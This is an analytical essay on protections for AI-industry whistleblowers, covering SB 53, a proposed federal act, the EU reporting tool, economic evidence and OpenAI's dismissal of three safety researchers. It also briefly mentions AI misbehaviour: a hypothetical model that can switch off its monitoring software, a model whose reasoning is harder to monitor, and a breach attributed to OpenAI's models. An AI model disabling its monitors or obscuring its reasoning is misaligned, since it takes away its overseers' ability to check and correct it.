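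Equity affects both whether and when employees speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, in a post that drew over 115 million views. He had worked there for four months, and staff have to stay for six before any stock vests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon said this showed he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Most people would wait the remaining two months for their shares to vest, and by then a warning may come too late to be useful.

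Retaliation is hard to prove because employers can nearly always give another reason for their actions. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues deciding whether to raise a concern have to consider that the same could happen to them. OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 may have made them even more cautious.

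### The agreements that OpenAI's leavers signed

For years OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. The practice appears to date from 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger protection for AI workers and helps them raise concerns.

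The secrecy clause kept the arrangement hidden, because only somebody who refused to sign could safely describe it. Kokotajlo refused, and was prepared to give up $1.7 million to do so. He wrote in May 2024 that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

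The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI told former staff in a memo that it never had. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his stake. If the memo was accurate, OpenAI had kept hundreds of people quiet with a threat it never carried out. Altman said he had not known about the clause containing the threat, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it.

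On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies they were worried about. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism and not retaliate against staff who shared confidential information about risks.

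Companies met some of these demands quickly. OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation and says staff may report to government agencies. Anthropic stopped using similar terms in its severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones. AIWI reports that the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for stating that no such agreement can prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, while Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

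Several signatories have done well since. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic. Skilled AI researchers can find another job more easily than most people, so L may be smaller than they fear once they have sold their shares. But these signatories were willing to give their names, so their careers are weak evidence of what would have happened to the six who stayed anonymous.

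The letter's effect on the law is harder to establish. SB 53 and the federal bill address the concerns it raised, but AIWI itself says the letter's direct link to policy is unknown. The vetoed SB 1047 already contained whistleblower provisions.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", whom California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is still unclear how many people that includes, because a court could read it as a few specialists in catastrophic risk or as anyone who works on information security. The broader reading has some support in the text, because the Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike the one that governs developers' own incident reports, includes a theft of model weights that causes only financial loss.

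SB 53 protects covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The danger must meet the act's usual threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The act also protects covered employees who report any breach of its disclosure rules. Employees who turn out to be mistaken are still protected if they had reasonable cause for their belief.

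Other employees have protection only when they report a breach of the law, which may include SB 53. This protection comes from California's general whistleblower statute, which covers every industry. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the two laws fit together and notes that neither covers contractors, although developers often use them to test models.

Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025) lists the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's managers and other covered employees with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or the public, so Coxon's post would not have qualified. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' incident reports, although an employee who reports a violation of the law may go to any government agency.

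The act prohibits developers from adopting policies or contracts that prevent these reports. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to them once a year. The ban would have stopped OpenAI from using its old exit agreement to block a report to the Attorney General, but probably not an interview with a newspaper.

Large frontier developers must set up a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI warns that somebody with an honest but poorly supported worry may properly use the channel,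 lose their anonymity and then have no claim under the section if the company fires them.

If the company retaliates, the employee has to show only that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have treated the employee the same way without the report. These rules raise q, the chance of proving retaliation in the earlier calculation. A court can order the company to keep or reinstate the employee while the case continues, and in deciding this it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues. An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, less than 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million.

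### Who lost protection in the final weeks

The Legislature narrowed these provisions shortly before it passed the bill. In mid-2025 the protections applied to employees generally, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended on 5 September, lists the removal of contractors among the recent changes. The same amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the late amendments weakened safeguards critics had sought. Another change widened the protections by lowering the threshold from the 100 deaths or serious injuries set in an early draft.

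Ganz and Koch say in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators cut protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, so a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator. Evaluators are among the best-placed witnesses because they have no equity in the company and see its models before release.

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, thought the provisions were still too broad. They argued that California already protected anyone who reported lawbreaking, and that one industry did not need its own rules. They also objected to protecting reports of danger when no law had been broken. Whether a law was broken is a clearer test for employees and companies, because researchers often disagree about what is risky and a company cannot easily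 tell in advance which complaints will be protected.

The argument for restricting danger reports to safety staff has some merit. A researcher who loses an argument about a release could describe the disagreement as a catastrophic danger, which would make it harder for the company to dismiss them for poor work. The restriction should also mean that officials receive fewer but better-informed reports. It is much harder to justify excluding contractors and evaluators who do the same safety work as employees on these grounds.

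Narrow legal definitions can leave whistleblowers unprotected, as happened in finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud, but the Labor Department interpreted it as excluding many employees of those companies' subsidiaries. Gitau and colleagues report that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many for this reason. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. An AI worker who is unsure whether "covered" includes them has to set q low, and may stay silent even if a court would eventually rule in their favour.

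### A published plan gives staff something to report

The signatories of the 2024 letter mostly feared dangers that no law prohibited. A researcher who thought OpenAI had tested a model too little could show that the company had broken a promise but not that it had broken a law, so ordinary whistleblower statutes did not protect the researcher. SB 53 changes this by making a large developer's safety framework legally binding. An employee who knows that the company skipped a promised test can now report a specific illegal act, without having to show that the omission might kill 50 people.

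The ban on false statements works the same way. LawAI says this is the first time employees have had legal protection for correcting what a company says about its safety framework, although the protection covers only corrections made to the authorities. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had to rely on published documents to argue about whether OpenAI had applied certain safeguards, whereas an OpenAI engineer would have known.

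Insiders make a disclosure law easier to enforce. Suppose 50 people know that a published claim is false and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. An agency with no inspectors would be unlikely to have that good a chance of catching the false claim. In practice, colleagues influence each other, and fear can keep all 50 from reporting.

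A vague framework weakens this effect, and a developer that expects its staff to report breaches has one more reason to write one.

SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state about a specific catastrophic danger before it causes harm, except for certain deceptive behaviour by a model. It protects safety employees who report such a danger, but leaves the decision to them. Ganz and Koch argue that this puts the heaviest responsibility on the wrong people. They want the Office of Emergency Services to demand more detailed assessments from companies, so that fewer warnings depend on employees risking their jobs.

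Employees also doubt that a report would help. In an AIWI survey of staff at frontier developers, every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The survey suggests c is very low, though it probably attracted people who were already worried. California's Department of Justice will have to publish an annual report that combines information from whistleblowers' reports, which could show staff whether anybody responds.

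### The federal bill and the EU's reporting tool

No federal law protects private-sector AI workers who report a danger that is not illegal. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bipartisan bill to change this, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

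The bill sets a lower bar than SB 53, since it has no minimum number of deaths. But Gitau and colleagues object to its wording about failing to respond properly, which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. The bill also covers only breaches of federal law. Someone who told a federal agency that a developer had broken its California safety framework would have to rely on California's protection.

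A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department had not decided within 180 days, seek a jury trial in federal court. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and damages, and no employment contract could force the worker into private arbitration.

Double back pay may not include unvested equity, and the case law is unsettled. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Without the equity, a year's double back pay would be between $480,000 and $620,000, or about what the engineer would have earned anyway. Courts also usually subtract what a worker earns elsewhere, so an engineer who quickly found another job might get little back pay. Gitau and colleagues would name equity in the bill and add fines of up to 1% of the company's worldwide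 revenue, or up to $100 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

The Senate bill and a matching House bill are both still pending, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*. They will lapse with the present Congress in January unless they become law first. In June 2026 Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress always passes a defence bill. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of the same month, also has a section on retaliation. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Jan Schakowsky's office, describes a narrower bill that would protect workers who report wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission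 oversees. Its sponsors introduced it on 9 October, the same month the commission confirmed its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic.

The EU has gone further in setting up a channel for reports. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox for anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions, all without giving their name. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office aims to tell them within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done.

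When the tool opened, people who used it to report a breach of the AI Act had confidentiality but no automatic protection from retaliation. The EU's Whistleblower Directive was due to cover them from 2 August 2026. The directive protects a wider group than either American text, including contractors, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the whistleblower's report. If a whistleblower suffers harm after reporting, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

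| | California: SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU: AI Act and Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Safety staff for dangers; all employees for broken laws | Employees and contractors, current and former | Workers, contractors and some people close to them |
| Danger that breaks no law | Only if catastrophic | If "substantial and specific" and the company responds badly | Not covered; the report must concern a breach |
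| Outside recipients | Attorney General and federal authorities; any agency for broken laws | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | National authorities and the AI Office |
| Going to the press | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if official channels fail or danger is imminent |
| Main remedies | Court orders, damages, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Set by each country |
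| Position in December 2026 | In force | Pending | Tool open; legal protection due since August |

An engineer in San Francisco can use the European inbox, and Ganz and Koch suggest that some Americans may prefer it if no American office has the same expertise. But European law would offer little protection to an engineer dismissed in California, and SB 53 does not list the Commission among the recipients of protected disclosures, so the engineer would be relying mostly on anonymity.

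### What happened to people who reported fraud

AI whistleblower laws are too new for anyone to measure their effects, so the best evidence comes from finance. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. This figure excludes employees who stayed anonymous, who may have suffered less.

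They also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health-care companies often do business with the government, and the False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Other differences between the industries might explain part of the gap.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect of money more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They used rulings by US appeal courts that changed how much whistleblowers in different parts of the country could expect to gain from lawsuits under the same act. When the expected reward rose, people filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, and more of them ended in a settlement, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract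 weak claims.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and a share of its fines would not be worth much. Thirty per cent of the $1 million maximum is $300,000, about half a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. The proposed FRONTIER Act would allow a $30 million fine for a violation lasting 30 days, and 30% of that would be $9 million, more than Kokotajlo's whole stake. The SEC already pays 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, so an employee who proved that a developer had misled its investors about safety could become rich. Rewards of this size might also tempt an employee to let a violation continue while the fine grows.

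Employees may also be more willing to speak out if they would lose less by doing so. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021) that workers sent regulators more complaints about workplace safety when their state paid more generous unemployment benefits. Unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an AI engineer, but a guarantee that they could keep their equity might.

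Whistleblowing seems to change how companies behave. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017), Jaron Wilde studied companies whose employees had complained to the government under Sarbanes-Oxley, and compared them with similar companies that had faced no complaint. After the complaints, the accused companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the difference lasted at least two years. Some of them might have improved anyway, if employees tend to complain when a company is at its worst.

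Company accounts can usually show whether a fraud whistleblower was right, but an AI researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster may never be proved right or wrong, because the disaster probably won't happen even if the estimate is correct. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. No reward scheme based on fines would pay for such a warning, and few courts would know how to judge it.

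Many of these worries may be easier to deal with inside the company. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than a million reports to the internal hotlines of US listed companies. Companies with one standard deviation more reports had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, since staff at better-run companies may simply trust the hotline more. But it suggests that directors of an AI company should worry if, quarter after quarter, they receive no reports through SB 53's anonymous channel.

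## What does disclosure do to relations between an AI lab and its staff?

Most employees will never report anything through a hotline, but disclosure rules still affect their work because someone at the company has to run the tests, write the system card and answer the evaluators' questions. Managers who know that outsiders will read the results may pay more attention to safety researchers, or they may try harder to control what those researchers write and whom they talk to.

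### When a finding has to be published

Suppose a researcher discovers, two weeks before a release, that a new model can switch off the software that monitors it. Fixing the fault would delay the release and cost the lab $5 million. If nobody outside the lab will hear about the fault, the researcher can only try to persuade the manager to fix it. If the system card has to report the fault, and customers' reaction would cost the lab $8 million, the manager saves the lab $3 million by waiting for the repair.

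Disclosure rules help employees only with findings that the company has to publish. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress about two OpenAI employees. According to the letter, they warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The letter, citing The New York Times, says the executives answered that quick testing was necessary to keep releases on schedule. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the public about such a warning, so the executives could reject it without explaining why to anyone outside the company.

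Publishing a finding may also change nothing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that its reasoning was harder to monitor.

### Lawyers, restricted access and deleted messages

A published finding can become evidence in a lawsuit, so managers have a reason to involve lawyers before anyone writes it down. US law generally keeps conversations between a client and a lawyer confidential if their purpose is legal advice. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, examines how companies use this protection after hackers break in. It draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and the technical investigators whom companies hire after a breach. Lawyers often ran the investigation. Some told the investigators not to recommend improvements or not to write a final report, and limited which of the client's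 staff could see the conclusions. As a result, the people repairing the system might never get a full explanation of what had gone wrong. Interviews can't show how common this is, but an AI developer whose model has broken into another company would have the same motive.

Something similar may have happened to Meta's research on children's safety. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies of how Instagram affected teenagers. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that current and former researchers had alleged to Congress that, after the leak, Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive research, including work on children using virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues since 2022. A leak alarms managers more than a scheduled report does, so a legal duty to publish might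 provoke a milder reaction.

A developer can keep its conversations with lawyers confidential, but that doesn't make the underlying facts secret. If its tests found a danger and it knowingly denied this in public, it would break SB 53, even if a lawyer had attended every meeting about the danger.

Managers can also make a report less likely by letting fewer people see a finding. In the earlier example, there was a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 people who knew a published claim was false would report it. If only ten people see the evidence, the chance falls to 18%. But if each reader also has a 3% chance of noticing a serious mistake in a safety test, the same cut in readers lowers the chance that anyone notices it from 78% to 26%.

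AI developers have good security reasons to restrict their staff's access to information, even when they have no bad news to hide. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security against foreign spies and rivals, partly by limiting which staff could discuss sensitive projects. Such restrictions usually also discourage whistleblowers, who need the same access as spies.

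Deleting records is harder to defend. For years, Google automatically deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them. When the games company Epic sued Google over its app store, the judge told the jury in 2023 that it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and Google lost. The instruction applied the logic of unravelling to records, since it let jurors count missing chats against the company that had deleted them.

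Employees may want messages to disappear too, if they fear that their employer will read them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its review, and Wang was a programme manager (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

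Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They denied working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their letter and posts, OpenAI's statements and press reports give two accounts that conflict on almost every important point.

| | OpenAI's side | The researchers' side |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated breaches of policy and a loss of trust; nothing to do with raising safety concerns | A pretext for punishing contact with outside safety groups |
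| The rules | "Clear policies" | The company was still writing the rules during the investigation |
| Korbak | No details published | Talking to METR was his job; OpenAI gave him only a spoken reason |
| Balesni | No details published | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and senior people knew about his work |
| Wang | No details published | She opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes |
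| September press report on Astra's design | Reportedly the start of the inquiry | They were not the source |

Neither side disputes that Korbak dealt with METR for OpenAI or that Wang opened the email. She says that OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not removed the access when she asked. Balesni's side accepts that he shared material with people outside the company, so the disagreement is partly about whether that material was still confidential after he edited it.

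On 22 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the security staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats on the messaging app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected them of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, METR's partner in reviewing the breach.

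Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI can't easily show that the researchers leaked anything, and the researchers can't use the messages to clear themselves. OpenAI had some reason to be nervous because, as Free Press Journal also reports, the authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Attorneys general had also told the company to preserve documents about the breach, so it can legitimately object to staff discussing the breach in messages that delete themselves.

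OpenAI's statements leave unclear whether the researchers' contact with METR contributed to their dismissal. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. But OpenAI told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that some of it did concern that work. METR declined to comment.

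Companies seldom publish the details of a dismissal, because the employee might sue or the details might be secret. OpenAI's silence is therefore weak evidence that its reasons were false. The researchers also have an interest in having their own version believed, and none of them answered NPR's interview requests.

Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers and so have a stake in the dispute, draw a much firmer conclusion in their opinion piece. They point out that Sam Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September, and that OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, with its promise of outside audits, two days before the dismissals. The sequence is embarrassing for OpenAI but is weak evidence of motive, because the inquiry reportedly followed an article of 1 September and OpenAI may have suspected a leak before it made either promise.

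Even if OpenAI was right about all three, its vagueness could discourage useful work. Evaluators need somebody inside the company to answer their questions. If OpenAI won't say which conversations broke its rules, that person can't know which ones are safe, and careful employees will share less than the rules allow. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups. A written list of permitted topics and an approved channel that kept a record would protect employees from later accusations and make a real leak easier to prove. SB 53 doesn't list private evaluators among the people to whom staff can safely report a danger, so it would not solve this problem.

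### What has happened since

OpenAI has said it still wants outside evaluators. An internal memo it gave to NPR "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and said the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. By 23 October the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to EconoTimes. The terms of those contracts will be better evidence of its intentions than the memo.

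On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anybody else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked it to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November, but a letter from members of the minority party can't compel a company to reply, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any answers.

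Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded from the dismissals that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face announced the first breach itself and outside researchers found the German wiki. The claim is more accurate for how an incident began, since outsiders can see the damage but usually not the warnings that managers ignored.

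Before these dismissals, in April 2024, OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Staff who sign letters, and staff who leave

Employees also learn about their own company from public disclosures. If a company limits access to each project, a researcher may first read about another team's failed safeguard in a system card or a newspaper. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI and that Wang had coined the word "pacing". In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits on AI progress,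 but the breaches and pressure from politicians may have influenced him as much as the letter did.

News of an incident can also unsettle staff at a rival lab. NPR reports that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's models caused, contributed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September.

Some employees leave because they want to publish more than their employer allows. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser at OpenAI, left in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish. In January 2026 he launched an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 and joined METR. WIRED reported that he thought it had become hard to publish good research at OpenAI, and that he told colleagues their team was under growing pressure to act as the company's advocate. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its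 economic research. At METR, Cunningham helped write the analysis of OpenAI's falling pretraining loss, which used the company's disclosures.

People also move from evaluators to AI companies. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni helped found Apollo Research, an evaluator, and Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. Such moves give evaluators friends inside the companies who can explain how things work. They also make it harder to tell a professional conversation from a private one, which matters when a company investigates a leak.

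Resignations can leave a company less cautious. If eight people on a team of 20 are seriously worried about the next release, and a frank report leads four of them to resign, the worried share of the team falls from 40% to 25%. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how the people who care most about an organisation's faults are often the first to leave, taking their complaints with them. For a regulator, a wave of resignations is therefore a warning about how cautious the remaining staff are, as well as about the company.

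Some employees still spoke out after the dismissals in October. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe. The report does not show what share of staff feel this way, but it suggests that firing people over their contacts with evaluators may not stop information from leaving the company. Some of it may go instead to journalists, who can do less with technical details and are under no agreement to keep them confidential.

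### Scarce skills and valuable shares

AI researchers can bargain with their employers because they are hard to replace. California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so a researcher there can resign and immediately join a rival. But Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some staff in Britain from working for competitors for up to a year.

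Google's employees used this power in 2018, after they learned that the company was helping the US military analyse drone footage. About 4,000 signed a petition against the contract and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. The staff had persuaded Google to give up one contract, a small part of its business, but had no way to hold the company to the wider promise.

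Equity gives staff little reason to oppose a short delay but a strong reason to oppose the halt that some of the employees in the Axios report want. If a delay cut the company's value by 2%, somebody with $3 million of shares would lose $60,000, about six weeks' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Many people would accept that for a safer model. If a long pause halved the company's value, the same person would lose $1.5 million.

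Powerful employees will not necessarily side with those who want more disclosure. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days. This was the industry's most impressive display of staff power, and it served the interests of shareholders. The crisis had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, though many staff may have acted out of loyalty, or because the board had explained so little.

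### What publishing salaries did to workplaces

Researchers have not measured how safety disclosures change relations between AI companies and their staff. They know more about the effects of disclosing pay, another subject that employers often prefer to keep quiet.

In 2010 Californians learned that Bell, a small and mostly poor city, was paying its city manager almost $800,000 a year. The state then required all cities to post salaries online. In *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (2017), Alexandre Mas compared cities that had to start doing this with cities that already did. In the cities that had to start, top managers' pay fell by about 7% and their quit rate rose by 75%. The cuts were larger where pay was high in dollar terms, but not where it was high compared with cities of similar size and type. Mas concluded that the cuts came from voters' dislike of large salaries, and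 not simply from their finding out which managers were overpaid.

The public could react to AI safety reports just as crudely. A developer that describes ten dangers may suffer more than one that looked for only two, and the researchers who found the ten may get the blame. Some might then leave, as the city managers did. But anyone can compare two salaries, while reading a safety report takes expertise. Customers and voters may ignore most of these reports, which would spare the researchers blame but also give them less influence over their managers.

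Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson argue in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (2023) that employers bargain harder when workers can learn each other's pay. Suppose one of ten engineers asks for a $10,000 rise. If pay is secret, agreeing costs the company $10,000. If the other nine will find out and demand the same, agreeing costs $100,000, so the company has a much better reason to refuse. They tested this idea with US state laws that protect workers who ask about colleagues' pay. Wages fell by about 2% overall, and fell least in occupations where individuals had little bargaining power to begin with, for example because a union negotiated for everyone.

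A manager may refuse to delay a release over one researcher's objection for fear of having to treat every later objection the same way, just as a manager may refuse one employee a pay rise for fear that colleagues will want their own. But a pay rise benefits only the person who gets it, while a repair to a model benefits everybody. Researchers also have more to gain by acting together than by bargaining separately, because managers can refuse one person's request as a special case more easily than they can refuse a petition from 394 people.

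For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani hired Indian factory workers for a month and put them in small teams. In some teams everyone earned the same daily wage, and in others the workers who had been more productive at the start earned more. Attendance was 18 percentage points lower among workers who earned less than their teammates than among workers on the same wage in equal-pay teams, even though each absence cost them a day's pay. Their output also fell. But when workers could easily see that their better-paid colleagues produced more, unequal pay had no detectable effect on attendance or output.

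AI researchers are much richer than these workers and complain about danger and trust, so we can't infer anything about a lab from the size of the effect. The finding about visible reasons is more useful. Employees may accept a decision they dislike, such as releasing a model over a colleague's objection, if they can see the evidence behind it. OpenAI's remaining staff could not see why three co-workers had lost their jobs, and Korbak and colleagues say that rumours took the place of an explanation. A company that can't publish its reasons could still show the evidence to a few trusted employees who aren't managers, and let them tell everyone else whether the explanation was true.
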